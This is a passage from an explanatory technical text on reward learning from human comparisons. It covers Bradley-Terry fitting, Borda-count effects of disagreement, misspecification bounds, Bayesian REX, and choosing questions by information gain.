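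Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and lose one point from seeing the information, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 50 points. Showing the information then gains students 9.2 points on average. But if everyone answers according to their own interests, the information loses 80% of its comparisons, and Bradley-Terry puts its utility 1.39 below the alternative. The estimate would be the same if the low-income students gained 5,000 points.

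Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted utilities rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof uses the earlier result that, at the best fit, each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. An option's expected win rate rises with its utility, so if all options face the same mix of opponents, a higher win rate must mean a higher utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did so independently. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that a popular method without a separate reward model also ranks options by Borda count.

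The Borda count and average utility can rank options differently even when the majority is right about every pair. For example, a chatbot might give three responses, A, B and C, where C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If people always pick the response they like better, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C every time. A has the highest average utility, and most people prefer it to either alternative. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70%, because B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A, with utilities of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

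Without C in the dataset, A would rank first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates of this kind. These are common in language-model data because a model often words the same answer in many ways. The paper's remedy gives less weight to options that resemble many others. In a test with language models as annotators, extra near-duplicates changed the standard estimates much more than the reweighted ones. The remedy needs a measure of similarity, and a poor measure would treat responses that differ in an important detail as duplicates.

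The example also shows why people might answer dishonestly. If everyone in the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 40%, C's would be 50%, and A would come first.

Halpern and colleagues describe another common practice, replacing the answers about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks options by how many majority votes they win, so A would come first here. But the Pell Grant information would still lose, and a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous one.

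One argument for Borda is that it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. The usual complaint, as Halpern and colleagues note, is that this rewards blandness. Average utility has a different weakness, which Siththaranjan and colleagues mention themselves: a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else.

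In general, no algorithm can recover average utility from anonymous answers. Procaccia and colleagues prove this for two people who each follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their pooled answers. Both people might prefer A by 0.41 in utility, or one might prefer A by 6.9 while the other prefers B by 1.4. The pooled answers look the same in both cases, but the average utility gap is 0.41 in the first and 2.8 in the second. Labelling each answer with the person who gave it would tell the two cases apart, provided each person answered enough questions.

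Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. They assume that every person follows Bradley-Terry with utilities between 0 and 1 and answers a single question. For any method there is then some population for which the best possible average utility exceeds the one achieved by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

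With β at 5, this limit is about 2.5, so people could end up with 40% of the average utility they could have had. For large β, the worst case for a single fitted utility function is at least about twice the limit. Another method skips the utility function and looks for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats on average. Its worst case is close to the limit. Populations that mostly agree would lose much less than these worst cases.

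Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted utility function ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Ordinary lapses of attention might meet this condition, but opinions about the Pell Grant don't, because they vary far more than opinions about most other content.

### Detecting the disagreement

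Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a distribution of utilities, much like the distributions of ratings described earlier. In the simpler of their two versions, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the probability of preferring A to B is

$$F\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's model, except that each option has its own spread, σ. A large σ suggests that people disagree about the option or that something hidden affects their answers. Collecting more data doesn't shrink σ, because σ doesn't measure uncertainty from having too few answers.

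One test of the idea used a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. Annotators picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The network received no label showing which criterion applied. When it trained on only one half, differences between the responses' means explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When it trained on both halves, they explained only 53%, which correctly indicated that relevant information was missing from the data.

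The researchers then used the models to score responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The risk-averse versions score a response by the bottom 1% of its distribution.

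| Model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single utility | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single utility | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single utility | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities of fixed utility levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
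| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Until the researchers made them risk-averse, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. Risk aversion helps because a response that is helpful but harmful scores high under one rule and low under the other, and a cautious chatbot should avoid such a response.

The same caution would fail the low-income students. Information about the Pell Grant is worth −1 to most students and 50 to the rest, so the lowest value in its distribution is −1, and a risk-averse chatbot would leave it out. A developer can see from the distributions that people disagree, but needs to know who disagrees and why before deciding what to do about it.

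### Wrong beliefs and partial views

People can also disagree with the model because they misunderstand what they are watching. In the earlier example, a person imagined a fence behind the lawn, and this mistaken belief looked like a preference. A partial view has a similar effect. Suppose the delivery robot's clips show the street but not the parcel, which the fastest trips often damage. People who pick the fast clips don't want damaged parcels, but their answers raise the estimated utility of fast driving, and more answers about the same clips would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

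Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied mistaken beliefs in people who demonstrate a task. They prove that if someone's beliefs about the effects of actions are wrong by at most Δ, the divergence between how the person acts and how the model expects them to act is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error, which is encouraging, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 800Δ. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs then allows a divergence of 8, meaning that the model could typically understate the probability of the person's actions by a factor of about 3,000.

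Their experimental results were more favourable than the bound. In three small grid worlds, moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk. The estimated reward gradually became less accurate as the demonstrators' belief did. Ten real people also played a moon-landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed model from near-perfect play to play that imitated these people, the estimated reward steadily improved. But the algorithm only had to estimate one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, and a reward function with many weights can be wrong in more ways.

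The algorithm may have less information than the people whose answers it learns from. For example, people may be able to tell whether a lawn is wet, while a robot has to guess. Suppose crossing a wet lawn lowers their utility by four points. If the robot assigns only a 50% chance of being wet to lawns that are always wet, it has to infer a penalty of eight points to explain the answers. With a better sensor, it would then apply the full eight points to wet lawns, twice the true penalty.

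Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse this situation. The robot uses an imperfect model of the world to estimate the hidden states along each trajectory, and then fits a weighted sum of features to the comparisons. They assume that the answers follow Bradley-Terry when the features come from the correct model of the world. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the error in the weights has three parts:

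$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; \sqrt{\zeta}$$

d is the number of features, N is the number of comparisons, and ε is the average error in the robot's beliefs about hidden states. ζ keeps the calculation stable when the features hardly vary, and ρ reflects how informative the least informative answers could be. More comparisons shrink only the first part. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly proportional to ε, which makes the other two parts proportional to √ε. Halving them then requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value. Once N is well above a problem-dependent constant times 1/ε, further comparisons help little.

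The bound is more useful for showing what limits the estimate than for predicting its error. As trajectory length increases, ρ falls exponentially. For ten-step trajectories with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, 1/ρ is about 485 million, so the first part of the bound would be enormous for any realistic number of comparisons.

### When there may be no utility function to find

In the cases so far, people had utilities that the algorithm failed to recover. Some preferences don't correspond to any utility function.

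The answers may form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A group can produce a cycle even if all its members are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives all three options the same utility and predicts a 50% chance for every answer, but the majority answer in each comparison actually has a 67% chance. Someone who looked only at the utilities would conclude that people don't care which option they get.

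Preferences can also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of a person choosing between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly larger flat in the secure country would be enough to make the person prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't be.

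A forced choice hides a person's inability to compare two options. Suppose someone chooses at random between staying and moving, whether the new flat is large or small, but picks the larger flat over the smaller one 95% of the time. With β set to 1 and the utility of staying set to 0, the best fit gives moving a utility of 0.66 with the larger flat and −0.66 with the smaller one. The model then predicts that the person will move 66% of the time when offered the larger flat and 34% of the time when offered the smaller one, but the actual rate is 50% for both. Letting people decline to compare two options would help, but only if the researcher keeps those answers. Christiano and colleagues discarded them.

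Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and they conclude that utility functions are at best approximate. They also object that a utility defined as a sum of single-step rewards can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. The designer would have to include every relevant promise in the description of the current state. Finally, they argue that preferences often come from reasons and values, which a utility function doesn't record. Two people may prefer the same route, one because it is quiet and the other because it is safe, and only their reasons show how each would judge a noisy but safe route.

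One of the richer representations that have been proposed scores each option separately on each value, and ranks one option above another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. Moving might then score 2 for freedom and 8 for security, moving to the larger flat 2 and 9, and staying 8 and 2. These scores fit all three comparisons. But an agent that has to act still needs a rule for choosing when neither option is better.

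The main reply to the argument is that an approximation can still be useful. A complete list of a person's comparisons would take up far too much space and give little guidance about new options, whereas a utility function is compact and covers them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They regard reward learning as suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing a country for someone to live in is not such a task, but the delivery robot's task probably is, since most people can weigh minutes against lawns.

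In the Pell Grant example, average utility exists, but the fit estimates it incorrectly. If a person's preferences are incomplete, there may be no correct utility to estimate, and a different selection of questions would produce a different utility function that represents the person no better. A researcher can still test how well the function predicts new answers, but it would be wrong to read small differences in utility as the person's considered judgement.

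### How much does a small misfit cost?

No model of human answers is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the estimated utility function. Most of the theory on this question concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons.

Hong and colleagues prove that the estimate can be badly wrong in the worst case, even when the assumed model is nearly right. For any dataset of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the model, but whose true reward function differs from the estimate by more than half the largest possible squared error. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In their illustration, a person with certain unusual goals becomes a billion times more likely to choose actions within a tiny range around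 the recorded one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it looks more like a deliberate attempt to mislead the estimate than a human bias.

Under an extra condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,\overline{D}$$

where D̄ is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. With c at 0.1, a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared error of 0.2. The condition requires this curvature to stay above c everywhere. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. This sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

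Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues never establish when the curvature condition should hold, and that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for reaching the door are numerically very close but lead to opposite behaviour. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

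They prove that, by this measure, the standard models of demonstrations do not guarantee a small error in the reward function, however small the mismatch in behaviour. Even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or how the environment works can produce an error of at least 0.5. A wrong β is harmless in their setting because it changes the scale of the rewards but not the order of the policies.

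The result about discounting comes from potential shaping, which adds bonuses that cancel out over a complete trip, but only at the discount factor they were built for. Suppose the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the person uses 0.90. Bonuses that cancel at 0.95 do not change how well a reward function explains the demonstrations, so the algorithm may include very large ones. At 0.90 they no longer cancel, and large enough ones outweigh everything the person cares about.

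Comparisons of complete trajectories also leave shaping unknown, so the same danger probably applies to them, though not to Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of any length. Skalse and Abate add that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results. For example, a weighted sum of minutes and lawns cannot include a large bonus at the fountain. But the restriction helps only if the set contains the true reward function.

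The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask whether a large error is possible, while Hong and colleagues ask how large the error is on average when the curvature condition holds. The average error seems more relevant when the reward function has a few well-chosen features and the data are varied, but the lack of a guarantee against large errors is a more serious concern for a neural network that can represent almost any reward function.

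Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study comparisons directly and find that the most one-sided ones cause the most trouble. In their example, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time, and the model has to predict the choice between A and B. Two training runs differ slightly, and one learns 99.99% for A over C while the other learns 98.01%. Multiplying the odds gives a 99.5% chance that people prefer A to B according to the first run, and 50% according to the second. (The paper prints the first figure as 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

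The curvature in Hong and colleagues' bound helps explain this. For a comparison with one unknown weight, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That product is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A misfit that hardly matters on a close question can therefore shift the estimate a long way when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so comparing each of two good options with the same terrible one is a poor way to find out which of the two is better.

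## How is uncertainty measured, and which questions reduce it?

A single best-fitting utility function doesn't show how many others fit almost as well. In the lawn example, where each minute subtracts one point and β is 1, a penalty of four points for crossing a lawn best fits the person's two answers. But those answers are 90% as probable with a penalty of three or five points as with four, and 63% as probable with a penalty of two.

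Bayesian methods keep every candidate and give each one a probability. Bayes' rule multiplies how well a candidate explains the answers by how plausible it was beforehand:

$$P(U \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid U)\, P(U)$$

The result is the posterior. Suppose every lawn penalty from 0 to 20 points was equally plausible at the start. After the two answers, the posterior gives a 90% probability to penalties between 1.0 and 7.5 points. If crossing the next lawn would save the robot five minutes, the best estimate favours crossing, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the true penalty is above five points and crossing would be a mistake.

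With one unknown number, a computer can find the posterior by trying many values. This is impractical with 64 weights, because trying ten values for each would require 10⁶⁴ combinations. Algorithms instead draw a large sample of utility functions, in which more probable functions appear more often.

### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the 2020 Atari method of Brown and colleagues, draws such a sample. Its network learns 64 features of the game screen from the ranking of the 12 recorded games and from the side tasks. The researchers then freeze those features and store their totals for each recording, which leaves only the 64 weights in the last layer uncertain. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples sets of these weights.

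The chain starts from a random set of weights. At each step, the program changes every weight by a small random amount, rescales the set to a fixed length, and computes the probability of the rankings under the new weights. If the rankings are more probable, the chain moves to the new weights. If they are less probable, it moves with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one, and otherwise stays. In the lawn example, the chain would accept a proposed move from a penalty of four to a penalty of two 63% of the time, and would always accept the reverse move. Over a long run, it therefore spends 63% as much time near two as near four, which matches the posterior.

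Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps for each game. They discarded the first 5,000, which still depended on the random start, and kept every twentieth set after that because neighbouring sets are nearly identical.

Each step takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and a check of 66 pairs, which is why 100,000 samples took about five minutes. With standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a single sample for an Atari game required training an agent for more than ten hours on a graphics processor, so 100,000 samples would take over a century on one machine.

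The drawback of this fast method is that the posterior covers only the last layer and treats the features as certain. The method also uses the rankings twice, once to learn the features and again to sample the weights, so the posterior is probably narrower than it should be. Leaving the rankings out of the feature training would avoid this, but when Brown and colleagues tried it, the score fell from over 5,500 to under 200 in the shooting game Beam Rider and to zero in the racing game Enduro.

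### How well agents played

An agent needs a single reward function to train on, so Brown and colleagues tried both the average of the sampled weights and the most probable set. When utility is a weighted sum, a policy's utility under the average weights equals its average utility over the whole posterior. The average weights are therefore sufficient if the only goal is to maximize expected utility.

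The table gives average game scores. T-REX fits a single reward network to the same 12 ranked games, and GAIL trains an agent to imitate good recordings.

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX, average weights | Bayesian REX, most probable weights | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
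| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Agents trained with Bayesian REX beat the best recording in every game and beat T-REX in three of the five. These gains may not come from sampling the posterior, because Bayesian REX also used the side tasks and passed its rewards to the learning algorithm in a different form. Enduro gives the clearest evidence for using more than the single best fit, since the average weights led to more than three times the score of the most probable ones. (The paper's appendix swaps the column labels for these two sets of weights, but its separate tests of the Enduro and Space Invaders agents agree with the labels used here.) The rankings came from the true game scores, so they contained no human error.

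Brown and colleagues could compare Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian learning from demonstrations in small grid worlds, because planning there is fast. They generated 100 random six-by-six grids and measured how much less reward each learned policy earned than the best possible policy.

| Method and data | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
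| Bayesian REX, ranked random runs | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Standard Bayesian, random runs | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

With two or five runs, optimal demonstrations were far more useful than ranked random behaviour, since two ranked runs make only one comparison. By ten runs, which make 45 pairs, the ranked runs had caught up. For the last row, the researchers had no rankings, so they generated random runs and labelled them as worse than the demonstrations. Bayesian REX did worse than the standard method at every sample size in this test, because knowing that an expert beats random movement doesn't help much in telling which good policy is better. The standard method failed badly on random runs because it assumed they came from an expert.

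### A lower bound on a policy's utility

The posterior can also show how badly a policy might turn out. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times and averaged its feature totals, written Φ_π. Every sampled set of weights w then gives an estimate of the policy's utility:

$$w \cdot \Phi_\pi$$

They took the 5th percentile of these estimates. If the posterior is right, there is a 95% chance that the policy's true utility is at least this high.

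Suppose the delivery robot can take a four-minute route across the lawn or a nine-minute route on the pavement. Under the posterior from the two answers, the lawn route has an average utility of −8.2 and a 5% lower bound of −11.5. The pavement route has a utility of −9 regardless of the lawn penalty. A robot that maximises expected utility would cross the lawn, while one that maximises the lower bound would stay on the pavement.

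In Beam Rider, the bound ranked four partly trained agents correctly. Their bounds were 7.9, 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5, and their true scores were 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587. It also ranked four games that one of the researchers played, including one in which the player moved and fired convincingly while trying to miss. These tests show that the bound can rank policies, but not that true utility lies above it 95% of the time.

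A low bound can also mean that a policy is unfamiliar. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent trained on the most probable weights scored 401 points, while the best recording scored 32. The agent's average predicted utility was 98, but its lower bound was −370. No recording showed a hit on the top rows of bricks, so the rankings couldn't rule out that hitting them was bad. Adding two ranked runs, one from this agent and one from an agent that did nothing, raised the bound to 289.

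### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

Sampling every weight in a large neural network is much harder than sampling only those in the last layer, so many researchers use an ensemble instead. They train several networks from different random starting points, often on different parts of the data, and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty.

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five T-REX networks. In Beam Rider, the ensemble's lower bound was −120 for the worst of the four partly trained agents and −304 for the best, so it ranked the worst above the best. Its bounds were more sensible in Enduro and Space Invaders. Part of the difference from Bayesian REX may come from the calculation, because the ensemble's bound also included random variation between runs. Agents trained on the ensemble's reward did about as well as those trained with Bayesian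 REX in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, but scored zero in Seaquest. Dropout, a method that uses less computation and randomly switches off parts of one network, led to the highest score in Beam Rider (7,243) but a very poor one in Breakout (53).

Driss and colleagues found a more basic problem with ensembles that are trained while questions are still being asked. They gave each of several agents its own reward network from an ensemble. If the networks had represented the posterior well, the agents would have tried out different ideas of what the person wanted. Instead, the networks became so similar that the agents performed much like a method with a single best-fitting reward function. All the networks learn from the same few answers in much the same way, so their predictions can agree even about situations that no answer has covered.

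A Gaussian process represents uncertainty about utility as a probability distribution over whole functions rather than over a list of weights, in which trajectories with similar features tend to have similar utilities. The possible functions stay close together near trajectories that people have compared many times and spread out further away. Unlike a weighted sum, a Gaussian process can represent the preferences of a person who likes a robot to move faster up to a certain speed and dislikes it beyond that.

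In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık (2020) used this approach with comparisons that the algorithm chose, and reports that it learned such reward functions efficiently in simulations and a user study. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that the approach was chosen because Bayesian learning is difficult in practice for functions with many parameters, which otherwise restricts researchers to simple forms. Some earlier Gaussian process methods predicted the outcome of each comparison directly from both trajectories' features at once. Bıyık's version gives each trajectory its own utility, which halves the number of inputs. However, someone still has to supply a short list of features, and exact calculations become slow as the number of trajectories grows.

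### Choosing by volume removal

Once an algorithm has a posterior, it can look for the question that would improve it most. One way is to ask how much probability an answer would be expected to remove. An answer multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that answer, which makes the total smaller until the algorithm rescales it to 1. Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected drop. For a choice between A and B, the drop is

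$$1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

where P(A) is the probability, averaged over the posterior, that the person will pick A. This is largest when each answer has a 50% chance.

The algorithm can't learn from an answer it could already predict, but avoiding such questions doesn't guarantee that it learns anything. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that a pair of identical trajectories always maximizes the volume removed. Either answer halves the probability of every candidate, which removes half the volume but leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

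Pairs that are merely similar cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 could halve that range, but few people could tell the two speeds apart.

### Choosing by information gain

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the utility function. Uncertainty here means entropy. For an answer with probability p, the entropy in bits is

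$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain from a question is then

$$H\big(\text{average of } p \text{ over the posterior}\big) - \text{average of } H(p)$$

The first term is high when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be hard to predict even if the algorithm knew the person's utility function, because the person is close to guessing. A good question is hard for the algorithm to predict and easy for the person to answer.

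Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible lawn penalties, 0.8 and 5.2 points, and that β is 1. The table compares three questions the robot could ask.

| Question | Chance of first option if penalty is 0.8 | Chance of first option if penalty is 5.2 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn route that saves three minutes, or pavement? | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
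| Two identical pavement trips | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lawn route that saves ten minutes, or pavement? | 99.99% | 99.2% | 0.01 | 0.004 bits |

For the question about three minutes, each answer has a probability of 50% averaged over the two penalties, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the penalty were known, the person's answer would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the robot can expect to gain 0.53 bits of information about the penalty by asking. After the answer, the robot is 90% sure of one penalty. The answer to the question about identical trips also has an entropy of 1 bit, but the person can only guess, so the robot learns nothing about the penalty. Everyone would accept a route across the lawn that saves ten minutes, so that question is easy to answer, but the robot learns almost nothing from it.

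A common shortcut with ensembles is to ask about the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. This also avoids pairs of identical options, for which every network predicts 50%. But it depends on the networks disagreeing where the answers leave room for doubt, and Driss and colleagues found this disagreement lacking. They point out that one of the strongest recent methods for simulated robots picks its questions at random from the agent's current behaviour. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that selection methods for neural networks often approximate how much an answer would reveal, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* computes information gain from a distribution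 over a reward network's parameters.

### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and about a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier. With these questions, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart in the two simulations.

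At the end of each simulation, participants watched two trajectories, each optimised for a reward function learned with one of the criteria. They tended to prefer the trajectory based on information gain. In tests with simulated users, information gain also needed fewer answers than the other criterion and no more computation. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain standard for preference learning.

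Letting people answer "about equal" narrowed the difference between volume removal and information gain in the simulated tests, but information gain still learned faster. With that option, the algorithm can predict that someone will call two identical trips equal, so volume removal no longer favors them.

Driss and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about easy questions by making the robots' behaviour more varied. Their simulated evaluators answered at random when two clips differed in true reward by less than 10%. In one walking task, the varied agents reached a reward of about 750, compared with about 400 for the method that asks random questions about a single agent. With perfect evaluators, the two methods did about equally well. Varied behaviour also helped most when there were few answers. In a simple navigation task, it gave much better results after four questions but no advantage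 after ten.

### Information about what?

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights equally, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the robot does. If crossing any lawn on its route would save at least ten minutes, the robot makes the same choice whether the penalty is two points or three.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) shows that a large reduction in reward error can bring only a small improvement in decisions. Its method reduced the error in the reward function by 84% and 97% in two navigation tasks, compared with the best alternative, but the share of correct decisions rose by only five and one percentage points. In the task where decisions improved less, the robot already made about 90% of them correctly before it asked any questions. The study used ten simulated users.

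Some newer methods aim their questions more narrowly. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians which of two sets of patient outcomes is better. It uses their preferences only to estimate a treatment's effect on a particular population, so it picks the question that should reveal most about that effect. *Asking Smarter Questions* looks for trajectories that differ in the features whose weights are still uncertain. It also gives every feature its own β in each question, assuming that people will focus on the features the robot is learning about. Bıyık's 2022 thesis also covers choosing questions by regret, which puts more weight on mistakes that would leave the person much worse off.

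*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) constructs new options from a continuous range instead of choosing them from a list, and models answers about nearly identical options as unreliable. All these methods usually pick one question at a time, and the question they pick isn't always the first in the best series. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a limit on how many answers its method needs that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas earlier guarantees mainly covered the worst case.

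### Should demonstrations come first?

Palan and colleagues combine demonstrations and comparisons in a method called DemPref. A few demonstrations give a rough posterior over the weights, which then serves as the prior for the comparisons. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, ten comparisons with one demonstration achieved what took 30 without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. With the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one.

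In one study, 15 people trained a physical robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better when trained with comparisons, and more of them wanted to use that system again. Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal. But people didn't find the combined system easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and volume removal sometimes produced pairs that were hard to judge. The study shows the value of adding comparisons to a demonstration, but not of adding a demonstration to comparisons, because no group used comparisons alone.

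Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, while a robot that already has one can ask better questions. This must be right when the robot asks only one question. When it asks several, choosing the best next question each time doesn't guarantee the best series, but starting with demonstrations did slightly better in their simulations.

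Ghosal and colleagues object to making this order a general rule. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people made many mistakes, even with the same β for both. Someone who acts almost at random will usually give a demonstration that reveals little, whereas an algorithm can choose two trajectories that make even an unreliable answer useful. It still makes sense to start with demonstrations if a robot will use both demonstrations and comparisons, but if the person is bad at the task and has little time, it may be better to skip demonstrations.

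β therefore matters for choosing questions as well as interpreting answers. A robot that overestimates β will assume people can distinguish 24.9 from 25.1 miles per hour, so choosing questions by information gain will no longer rule out such comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very good at comparisons and very bad at demonstrations. Using the correct β to choose questions made a large difference, because the default value understated how reliable the comparisons were. In their study of seven people, fitting β helped most when the algorithm could choose between comparisons and demonstrations.

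### When to stop asking

Each answer takes someone's time, and later answers usually reveal less. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question.

Suppose the robot keeps asking about lawns that save three minutes, as long as the next question is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits of information, the minimum that justifies asking. The first question is expected to provide 0.53 bits. If the person picks the lawn, the probability that the penalty is low rises to 90%, and a second question is expected to provide 0.21 bits. If they pick the lawn again, the probability rises to 99% and a third question would provide only 0.03 bits on average, so the robot stops. If the second answer contradicts the first, the probability returns to its starting value and the robot asks again.

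In simulations, this rule stopped the questions close to the best moment. Nobody has shown that it works with real people, and there is no obvious way to express their time in bits. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* uses a simpler rule, stopping after a fixed number of questions set by how much time the clinicians have.

### Questions about imagined trajectories

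Most of these methods need real or simulated trajectories to show people, which can be a problem if bad behaviour is dangerous to produce. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that needs no trajectories.

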